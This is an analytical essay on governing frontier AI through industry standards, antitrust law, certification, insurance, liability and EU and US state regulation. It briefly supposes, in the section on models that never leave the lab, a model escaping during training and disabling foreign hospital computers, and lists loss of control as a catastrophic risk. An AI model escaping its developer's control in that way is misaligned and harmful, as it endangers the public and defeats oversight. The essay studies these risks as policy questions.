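Suppose two labs both plan to release new models in March. If one waits until May to do more tests, some of its customers will switch to the other. If both agree to wait, neither loses customers to the other, but customers get both models two months late and cannot switch to get one sooner. A safety researcher would say the agreement solves a collective action problem, but to an antitrust lawyer it looks like two competitors agreeing to restrict supply.

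US law gives little support to the researcher's argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A 1988 case concerned standards. Makers of steel conduit for electrical wires had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Court held that antitrust law applied to them even though they had followed the association's voting rules.

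Writing a standard is still usually legal. Courts normally weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. A 2004 law confirms this approach for standards bodies and can reduce the damages they have to pay, but it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures and does not protect the companies that take part. Admitting Cohere and open-source developers would therefore help the Standards Authority in court and answer Gomez.

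The four reported tasks carry different amounts of antitrust risk. Rules for reporting accidents or qualifying auditors restrict competition very little, unless the members use them to exclude somebody. A joint decision to delay models is much riskier. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and warn that the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise the same concern. These are only allegations, but they give company lawyers a reason to keep speed off the agenda. That may be why the Authority's reported tasks don't include a coordinated slowdown, though no one has reported that as the reason.

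Amodei sought a waiver from antitrust law for this kind of cooperation, and the government does not appear to have announced one. A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would only partly solve the problem, because private plaintiffs can also sue under antitrust law and claim three times their losses. A waiver that stopped them would need a basis in statute. Until the companies have a waiver, each can still slow down by itself, but competition discourages it from doing so.

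### A FINRA without an SEC

The Standards Authority would copy FINRA without the public regulator above it, and this changes more than the name of the supervisor.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public supervisor** | The SEC | Federal government | None |
| **Who must take part** | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided |
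| **Strongest penalty** | Exclusion from the business | None at first, later no release in the US | Not set out |

An expelled lab could keep selling its models, but the members might withhold benefits such as incident reports or the approval that customers look for. The lab would weigh those losses against the profits from its best model, and the members would be reluctant to punish a large lab that paid much of the budget.

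The lack of a public supervisor also creates antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A private agreement between AI labs has no such protection. The joint actions that would be most useful in a race therefore carry the most legal risk, which a public regulator would reduce.

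Supporters can reply that a voluntary body is a first step. Hassabis planned a voluntary stage, and the Accord says it may later make sense to turn its commitments into law. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start". A government that wanted to regulate in two years would find it easier if tests, reporting forms and trained auditors already existed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding international rules now, and Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. The supporters' reply is convincing only if governments go on to regulate, and a private body that looks adequate could make it easier for them to put that off.

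### Who would be covered

The Authority would at first cover only some of the major AI companies. According to 李, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Leaving out open models partly answers the cartel charge, because small developers would not have to pay for tests. But it also means that the first assessments would not cover models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

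OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in all three current agreements. Google is in the working group and has signed the Accord, but not the Paris call. Meta has signed only the Accord. The American and Chinese governments have not signed the Paris call either. Hassabis wanted his rules to apply to foreign models sold in the United States, but a private body cannot keep such models out.

These gaps affect the members' own behaviour. The Standards Authority could give Anthropic good evidence about the precautions OpenAI and Google take. But Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would still not apply if Meta, xAI or a Chinese lab had an equally capable model and did not join.

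## Can customers, insurers and courts supply the missing incentive?

A lab that stays out of the Standards Authority will still have customers, carry some insurance and face lawsuits, all of which Cihon mentioned as reasons to follow a standard. These pressures can make it expensive to ignore a voluntary standard, even without a new regulator, but they apply more easily to an AI product than to the research behind it.

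### What a certificate does for a buyer

Suppose a reliable customer-service agent is worth $100,000 a year to a business, and an unreliable one is worth $40,000. Making the agent reliable costs its vendor an extra $30,000 per customer. If buyers can't tell the two apart, a vendor can sell an unreliable agent at the price of a reliable one and keep the $30,000. Buyers come to expect this and offer only $40,000. Vendors then have no reason to make their agents reliable, even though both sides could gain if they did.

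Now suppose there is a certificate that only reliable agents can get, and it costs the vendor $5,000 per customer. A certified vendor can charge up to $100,000 and keep $65,000 after paying for reliability and the certificate, which is more than the $40,000 it would otherwise keep. Buyers can now identify reliable agents, and the higher price they are willing to pay gives the vendor a reason to make its agent reliable.

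But suppose the same vendor could also isolate its unreleased models more securely, at an extra cost of $30,000 per customer. That would not improve the agent, so buyers would still pay no more than $100,000. Even an honest certificate that its research was secure would earn the vendor nothing unless some buyers cared about other people.

Businesses probably need certificates more than individual users do. Trout points out that anyone can look up how often a popular chatbot makes things up, whereas a business that builds AI into its operations may find the consequences very hard to foresee. According to the Linux Foundation (2026), companies in the AI supply chain now require evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and vendor evaluations. The foundation was launching a project to supply such evidence, so it had a reason to stress the demand. Trout adds that large customers practically insist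 that AI developers carry general liability and cyber insurance. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have also promised to protect business customers against some copyright claims. These demands and promises mainly protect the buyers themselves from losses.

A government has more reason than a business to ask about a developer's internal research, because an accident during that research could harm its citizens. It could make secure training a condition of a large contract, as the US Department of Defense does with other standards. The government would then be using its power as a customer for a public purpose that few private customers share.

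### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for them. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, certification combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. Certification covers data privacy, security, safety, reliability and societal risks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends it especially to companies in regulated fields such as healthcare, finance and defence.

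Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that agents passing the audit could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. He compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security audit that software startups use to reassure large customers. In his view, regulation is "hard to get right" and AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary promises, so insurance offered a third way to influence them.

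ElevenLabs was the first company to get insurance for its voice agents backed by certification under the AIUC-1 standard, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification puts an AI system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and the policy covers what the agents do after ElevenLabs' customers deploy them. The insurer may have to pay if an agent gives a caller bad information, so it has a reason to care how well the agent works. It has much less reason to ask who inside the company can copy an unreleased model. The standard also addresses societal risks, so it goes somewhat beyond the buyer's own losses, but companies still use it to certify agents they sell.

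AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while accredited auditors collect evidence and write reports. It therefore earns more money when more companies pass. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because they were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive claims. This is a better safeguard than the old auditors in Gujarat had, but it only works for harm that the policy covers. If AIUC tested too leniently for an uninsured harm, it would damage only its reputation.

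### The Appia Foundation and reusable evidence

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched the Appia Foundation to help companies prove that they meet AI standards. The first members included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and Armilla AI, a company that insures AI risks. Anthropic and Meta were not among the first members.

Assessors often have to work out for themselves how to check a requirement in an international standard. Appia plans to publish open specifications in two layers, one with requirements and guidance and the other to help assessors test whether a company meets the requirements. The specifications will come in modules, so that each company can use the ones that fit its role and pass its evidence on to its customers.

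For example, a lab might sell a model to a software company, which uses it in a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to see first. The lab would have the model assessed once. The software company would test its own tool and reuse the lab's evidence about the model, and the hospital would receive both sets of evidence. This could avoid a lot of repeated testing, but a mistake in the lab's evidence would affect every company that relied on it.

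OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluator should disclose in a report on a frontier model: which system it tested, what tools the model could use, how the evaluator tried to bring out the model's abilities, what resources were available and how the results were checked. These details help a reader tell a hard test from an easy one. OpenAI wants Appia to turn lessons from frontier development into specifications that others can use. OpenAI also now takes part in SC 42, where insiders had reported that it was largely absent.

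Demand for common evidence therefore seems to be drawing AI companies further into standards work, as Cihon expected. The Linux Foundation also cites the growing enforcement of AI laws as a reason for the project, so market demand is not the only cause. Appia's specifications are meant for assessing processes as well as products, so they could in principle cover a lab's research. But companies will choose modules according to their role, the component they supply and the rules they face. A hospital that buys a finished tool has no obvious reason to ask for a module about the lab's next model.

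### How an underwriter turns a standard into a price

Armilla's chief executive said he was joining Appia because shared criteria make AI systems easier to insure. An underwriter, who decides whether to offer a policy and on what terms, can use a standard at several stages.

Suppose a company that sells a customer-service agent wants $10 million of liability cover for a year. The underwriter looks at how many customers use the agent, whether it can move money, what claims similar products have led to and what an audit found. If she expects a 4% chance of a $2 million claim, the average cost is $80,000. She adds $40,000 for expenses and profit, which makes the premium $120,000, or 1.2% of the cover. Trout gives 0.3% to 3% as typical for policies against errors in technology products.

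Next, she excludes losses she cannot estimate and losses that might hit many policyholders at once. If a thousand companies use the same model, one flaw could produce a thousand claims on the same day.

She then offers a discount for precautions. Suppose the standard requires a human to approve large refunds, and this halves the chance of a claim. Expected claims fall to $40,000 and the premium to $80,000, so the company should adopt the precaution if it costs less than $40,000 a year. Without the discount, it would pay $120,000 either way and might skip the precaution. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that insured people take less care because somebody else will pay. In this example, the discount gives the company the same incentive it would have had without insurance. An insurer can create a stronger incentive when it has seen more accidents than the company and realises that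 the company is too optimistic about its risk.

Finally, the insurer has to check that the company keeps its precautions in place. The company could set up the approval step for the audit and switch it off a week later, so the insurer needs to monitor it or be able to refuse a claim if it was off. Some precautions are simple enough to be a condition of cover. For example, cyber insurers may require customers to use a second proof of identity as well as a password.

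There is fairly good evidence that insurers can reduce accidents in this way. In one American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount, and they then became 30% safer. But AI insurers have very few accidents to learn from, whereas car insurers have records of millions. When a risk is new, insurers often sell limited cover and wait to see what claims come in. Competition can also lead them to charge too little, partly because every new customer brings more data.

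### What insurers leave out

Few older insurance policies mention AI. Brokers generally expect these policies to cover the AI losses that companies have mostly faced so far, such as those from false statements and copyright violations, and courts tend to favour the policyholder when the wording is unclear. Insurers remember having to pay for cyberattacks in the 2010s under policies that did not mention such attacks. Trout reports that insurers are now writing more AI exclusions, and cites plans by Verisk, an insurance data company, to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

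An insurance exclusion for AI can push a company to meet a standard. If its customers insist on insurance and its ordinary policy no longer covers AI, the company may have to buy a separate policy and pass the audit that comes with it. But the exclusion also leaves some victims able to claim only from the company, which may not have the money to pay them.

Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies already exclude catastrophes such as warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total for 50 lawsuits over the same data breach. Insurers therefore have almost nothing to lose from the risks that worried Cihon most, so their discounts and inspections do little to reduce those risks.

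### Would catastrophic cover have to be compulsory?

Trout argues that insurance would have to be mandatory, because neither insurers nor AI companies would agree to enough of it voluntarily. The overconfidence, short-term thinking and free-riding that lead AI companies to take too little care would also make them unwilling to pay a fair premium. A company that could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe has even less reason to insure against one.

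Trout does not think this last problem is the most important one. Commercial insurers could cover a judgment of at most about $20 billion. The largest technology companies could pay that much themselves, although several AI startups probably could not have done so in 2025. Insurance could therefore add little to a rich company's ability to pay, but even a rich company might be unable to pay for the worst accidents. In the earlier example of an accident that does $10 trillion of harm, $20 billion would cover a five-hundredth of the damage.

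Insurers have their own reasons to refuse to cover AI catastrophes, since they have no record of past ones and hardly any court decisions from which to estimate their losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable terrorism cover became hard to find, and early nuclear power plants could not get cover at all. In both cases, governments pressed insurers to offer it, and insurers then began to model the risks seriously. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover might be available for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit. They would probably offer no cover above about $500 million.

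Simply requiring AI companies to carry insurance would not be enough. The table compares a mandate Trout expects to achieve little with the one Trout recommends.

| | Weak mandate | Recommended mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must buy** | Many developers and users of AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| **Which risks** | Mostly small accidents, with many exclusions | Named catastrophic risks, which the insurer may not exclude |
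| **How much cover** | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| **Who may sell it** | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only financially strong insurers that the developer does not own by itself |

The last condition matters because a large company can set up its own insurer, called a captive. It would then pay premiums to itself, and nobody outside the company would have a reason to check its precautions. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. Each would lose money if another had an accident, so they would have a reason to inspect each other and share the cost of safety research. If they could not agree, the government could make insurance companies pool the risk in a joint association.

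If the annual premium were 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $200 million in about a day and a half, so even a large discount on the premium would not persuade it to delay a valuable model. If the law required developers of frontier models to have cover, the insurer's main power would be to refuse it. The requirement would then resemble a licence, with the insurer acting as a private inspector who decides which developers get one.

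Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have written about cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell careful AI companies from careless ones well enough to charge them different prices. Trout accepts that this would be difficult, but replies that insurers could still require particular precautions and charge more to companies with larger operations. Charging by size would discourage companies from doing too much risky work, but it would not reward them for doing that work more carefully.

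Trout works for AIUC, which might benefit from compulsory insurance. But Trout sees little justification for a mandate covering the small and medium product accidents that AI policies now insure, so the argument does not simply serve AIUC's present business. Evidence from other industries also fits the argument, since insurance against routine pollution has had weak or even harmful effects, whereas insurance against large oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of AI, where experts understand the causes of accidents less well.

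### When a voluntary standard becomes evidence

Liability insurance only matters if somebody can successfully sue the policyholder. In a negligence case, that generally means proving that the policyholder's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Courts can use a voluntary standard to decide what care was reasonable, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that this already gives AI standards some legal force in the United States.

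Their main precedent is a 1932 case about tugboats. A tug had no working radio receiver, and cargo was lost. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found the owner negligent, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A company therefore cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors were equally careless.

Kierans and colleagues use the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as their standard for AI. A companion document for generative AI suggests that developers "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system with unacceptable risks. Unlike a product certificate, this suggestion covers research. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a frontier developer without such a plan may already be breaching its duty of care, especially if it has publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks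 and promised to work on shared standards.

That conclusion is plausible, but the paper cites no court decision that applies it to AI. NIST tells companies to adapt its framework to their own needs, so a developer could argue that a suggestion did not suit it. The victim would also have to show that having a plan would have prevented the harm. A lab that had a plan and decided not to use it would be in a different legal position from one that had none. Since 2023, several labs have published frameworks that set out when they would stop.

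### Would companies write demanding standards or weak ones?

Companies that expect courts to judge them by a standard have a reason to keep it easy to meet, but a weak standard protects them only if judges defer to it.

Suppose a safety test costs a lab $5 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 2%. The test prevents $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing, but no lab does it. The labs then write a standard that leaves the test out. If judges mostly follow industry practice, each lab saves $5 million and is not found negligent. If judges reason as in the tugboat case, a lab that skips the test is negligent and would pay $30 million on average (3% of $1 billion). In that case, the weak standard doesn't protect the labs, and they would be better off running the test and including it in the standard.

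Kierans and colleagues expect judges to hold companies to what is reasonable, even if most companies do less. Trout agrees that this is the ideal, but writes that courts mostly compare a company's behaviour with the industry's best practices. Companies can then keep their liability low by keeping those practices modest. An insurer that covered the whole industry might oppose a higher standard, because more of its policyholders would then be liable. It would still want every company to meet the existing standard, so it would help the worst companies improve without requiring more of the best.

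A lab that already does the $5 million test would want the standard to include it, because competitors that skip it would then look negligent. But if no lab does the test, no lab has this reason to want it included. Uncertainty about how judges will rule may therefore lead companies to prefer standards that require plans and records, which look responsible in court and cost fairly little, over standards that require a lab to stop at a particular level of risk.

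Strict liability would remove much of this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping the standard low. Trout favours it partly for this reason, although strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has.

A company's records can also be used against it in court. Kierans and colleagues recommend that developers document dangerous capabilities and safety decisions throughout development, since good records would help a careful company defend itself. But a memo showing that a manager ignored an engineer's warning would help the victims. A company can therefore reduce its liability by making fewer such records, without making anyone safer. Trout reports that cyber insurers have sometimes relied on legal manoeuvres of this general kind when these were cheaper than preventing harm. Public promises have the same drawback, because if a company promises a demanding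 precaution and doesn't take it, the promise makes that failure easier to prove.

### What if the model never leaves the lab's control in public?

Suppose a model that a lab has never offered for sale escapes during training and disables hospital computers in another country. The lab's customers had no reason to ask about the model, and its product certificates did not cover it. The lab's ordinary insurance probably excluded failures of critical infrastructure, so no insurer had checked the training run. Of customers, insurers and courts, only the courts gave the lab a reason to be careful, because its managers knew that victims could sue and demand its internal records.

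The threat of a lawsuit may make an AI lab more careful, but victims might have trouble getting the evidence to prove their case, even if the lab could pay damages. A proposed EU directive would have given people harmed by high-risk AI systems better access to company documents, but the European Commission dropped it in 2025.

Customers and insurers can therefore create market incentives to address many faults in AI products, including some that hurt third parties who can sue. They do not need a new law for this, though liability insurance would have little purpose without the existing law of negligence. For development risks, courts already provide some incentive, but serious insurance would probably require a mandate. Without a mandate, a group of large customers could still ask Appia for a module on the security of unreleased models and refuse to buy from labs that did not meet it, but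 they would have to pay more for a precaution that mostly protected other people.

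## What changes when law relies on standards that industry helps to write?

Governments can give companies a reason to follow standards when customers, insurers and courts have not. They can also decide what a standard must achieve, but they usually need engineers from industry to work out the details. The European Union uses standards this way for AI, and the results so far show some of what a law can and can't change.

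### From a requirement to a presumption

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the software's risks, use suitable data and run a quality management system, among other things. The Act does not specify how representative the data must be or how much risk is acceptable. EU product laws have left such details to standards since 1985.

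The European Commission, the EU's executive, first asks a standards body for the standards it needs. In 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and it revised the request in 2025 to match the final Act. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies then vote on it. If the Commission finds that the text meets the Act's requirements, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

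The company selling the hiring software may ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way, but that is likely to be more expensive and less certain. If it follows the standard, it can usually assess its own compliance, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out. The presumption gives companies equally strong commercial reasons to follow a harmonised standard and to influence its wording.

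### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission wanted the standards by August 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The first one, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it.

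Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the standards on risk management, bias, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity as still under development. If the seller of the hiring software follows only EN 18286, it therefore gets no presumption that its data or its human oversight is good enough.

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally called, gives the delays in standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons.

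When a law depends on standards, a slow standards committee can delay the law without persuading any legislators. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of delaying the standards on purpose, but offered no proof. There is also a fairer reason to delay the law, which is that companies can hardly prepare to follow standards that haven't been written. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) estimate that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice.

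The Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications", which could weaken any incentive to stall. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning to write any, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own by searching LinkedIn for people who said they took part or whom other members had named. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

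Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of experts at more than 200, but accepted that most came from industry and argued that technical standards need industry's knowledge. A year later, however, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire as evidence that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

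These results may not conflict. If all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list called themselves independent, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%. The share therefore depends partly on whether consultants on JTC 21 speak for themselves or for their clients. They do not have to say publicly who their clients are.

Counting experts is a poor way to measure influence, because the national bodies cast the votes. Some of these bodies publish lists of who sits on their AI committees, which are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry has more than half the members in France, Britain and the Netherlands, and only two of the 89 British members come from civil society. As in ISO and IEC, a multinational can sit on several national committees at once. One expert described watching people from seven countries agree with each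 other before realising that "they all have the same line manager". An officer on one national committee said that at most five people actually write the standards.

Other groups have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC helped with EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU also pays such groups to take part, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work. But these groups cannot vote, and the confederation's presentation to committee officers (ETUC, 2026) describes its formal right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

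CEN and CENELEC pointed the European Ombudsman to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter about the committee's work, but confirmed that working documents stay confidential. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman replied that important questions about transparency remained and asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require the standards bodies to be more open.

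### Whose risk counts

The history of EN 18286 is better evidence about capture than the membership figures, because it shows whether large companies got the text they wanted. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, unchanged. The Commission ruled this out because ISO/IEC 42001 is about risks to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

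Suppose a fault in the hiring software unfairly costs 1,000 applicants an average of €5,000 each in lost wages, or €5 million in total. Fixing the fault would cost the vendor €500,000, but it expects to lose only €100,000 in refunds if it leaves the fault alone. The vendor would therefore fix the fault if it considered risks to the applicants, but not if it considered only risks to itself. Whether the standard addresses this externality depends on how it defines risk.

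JTC 21 went through the international standard line by line and kept only what fitted the Act. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but it showed that an outsider with the power to refuse a standard can change what it covers. The Commission had strong grounds for refusal because the Act already specified whose risks mattered. It has weaker grounds where the Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable".

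Even strict harmonised standards would do little about the risks that worried Cihon most. The Commission requested these standards for particular high-risk uses of AI, and the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since harmonised standards for these models would take years, the Act provided for a code of practice that companies could use in the meantime to show that they comply. The Commission brought in independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the companies building the models had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend.

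The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, less than a year after drafting began, whereas EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's first request.

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. It lists four catastrophic risks that a company must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. The company must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, take precautions, protect the model against theft and report its findings to the Commission's AI Office. It must also normally bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents.

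As with the frontier safety frameworks, the company sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk. But it has to justify them to a regulator, and from August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine companies that break the underlying rules. This is more outside discipline than any of the voluntary agreements provides.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements, so the signatures mainly show how companies respond to a law rather than what they would do without one.

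The Code also has an important gap. The Act applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may never cover a model that a lab uses only internally, outside Europe.

### What the American states add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their own AI models. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of internal use. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks,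 and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards in a framework but lets the developer decide how strict they are. It also forbids the developer to ignore that framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. This could help the public a great deal if companies' promises stay as strict as before, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 11 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

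New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could then have followed its own framework and still broken the law. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition, so New York also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

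Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor can catch a company that publishes a strict framework and then ignores it, which outsiders could seldom do before. But if the auditor checks a company only against the company's own framework, the audit has the same weakness as audits under the White House Accord.

### Could regulators compete?

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would move some of that decision to outsiders. The state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The design resembles an older proposal for "regulatory markets".

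In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) suggested that governments set the outcome they want and license private regulators to achieve it. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. The paper's example is the danger that someone will deceive the AI that steers a commercial drone. A government might allow such deception to cause at most one crash in a million flights. One private regulator might require drone operators to run tests before each software release, while another might monitor flights as they happen. Every operator would have to hire a private regulator, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients' drones crashed too often.

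Clark and Hadfield hope that competition would draw money and talent into inventing better ways to regulate. They say this differs from self-regulation because elected governments, not companies, would choose the outcome. The original version of SB 813 was weaker in one respect, since developers could choose not to take part.

Operators would prefer a cheap and lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield warn of this danger, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a game-theoretic model in *Both Eyes Open* to study how a government could pay private regulators to do their job well.

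In the model, a good regulator spends 1 unit more than a lazy one on tools and staff. Suppose the good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while the lazy one never does. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have, and they behave safely only under a good one. The government has 1.2 units to spend on each company a regulator oversees.

The government could pay regulators a bounty only when they catch an unsafe company. Alternatively, it could use what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, paying regulators all the time but taking the money back if it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows each regulator's profit.

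| Payment | Good regulator | Lazy regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounty** | −1 | 0 |
| **Vigilant incentive** | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good regulator makes companies behave safely, so it has nobody to catch and loses the 1 unit it spent. Regulators learn to be lazy, and the companies become unsafe again. With the vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2, while the lazy one loses its payment because its companies are unsafe. A payment that the government never took back would not help either, because it would raise both regulators' profits by the same amount.

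More generally, if good regulation costs an extra *k* and a lazy regulator catches each unsafe company with probability *p*, the payment must be more than *k*/(1 − *p*²) to make good regulation worthwhile for the regulator. The probability is squared because the companies compete in pairs, and the regulator must catch both to keep its money. If *k* is 1, the payment must be more than 1 when *p* is zero, and more than about 1.33 when *p* is one half, because a lazy regulator then sometimes keeps the money through luck.

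The payment also has to be large enough to get good regulation started. If companies are reckless whatever the regulator does, a good regulator catches both of them only 36% of the time and loses 0.57 on average (0.36 × 1.2 − 1). The government would have to pay about 2.8 to make good regulation worthwhile in such a market. But Bova and colleagues find that very large payments also sustain strict regulation where the risks are low, which slows companies down for little benefit. Making regulators too good at catching unsafe companies can have the same effect. In their main example, a detection rate of about 60% comes closest to making companies careful only when society wants them to be.

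The model rests on the assumptions that the government can force companies to use a regulator and can find out what a regulator missed. The second assumption is reasonable for drones, because crashes are visible. It is much more doubtful for an AI lab, where the sign of a missed danger may be a near miss that only the staff know about, or the catastrophe itself. Incident reports like those that California and New York require would help, but the government would also need its own inspectors. Vigilant incentives therefore reduce how much regulating a government has to do, but it still needs expertise.

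### The costs of intervening

Kilian and colleagues warn that following harmonised standards will cost companies significant sums every year and keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI association and runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has interests on both sides. The warning is convincing for a small vendor of hiring software, which must pay for much of the same documentation as a large one, though the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Omnibus simplified these duties for smaller companies. The warning is much less convincing for rules on catastrophic risk, because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, and California's revenue threshold exempts most of those that can.

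Capture is a more serious problem, but it is not clearly a reason to leave standards to the market. Large companies also have great influence over international standards that no law requires, and nobody has the Commission's power to reject those. Capture can do more harm when a standard has legal force, because a weak harmonised standard protects a company from the regulator, whereas a weak voluntary one may do little more than mislead its customers. A government that gives standards legal force without checking them carefully could therefore leave the public worse off than if it had done nothing.

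The objection that governments may fix the rules too early is harder to answer. Bova and colleagues describe the dilemma that governments know little about a new technology's risks until it is widespread, and by then it is hard to control. The Commission wants harmonised standards to contain tests that anyone can repeat and that leave no room for arbitrary choices. Such tests make a standard easier to enforce, but hardly any exist yet for catastrophic risks. A test that legislators chose today might also measure the wrong thing in two years. A company could then pass it, receive the law's protection and have less reason to look for newer dangers.

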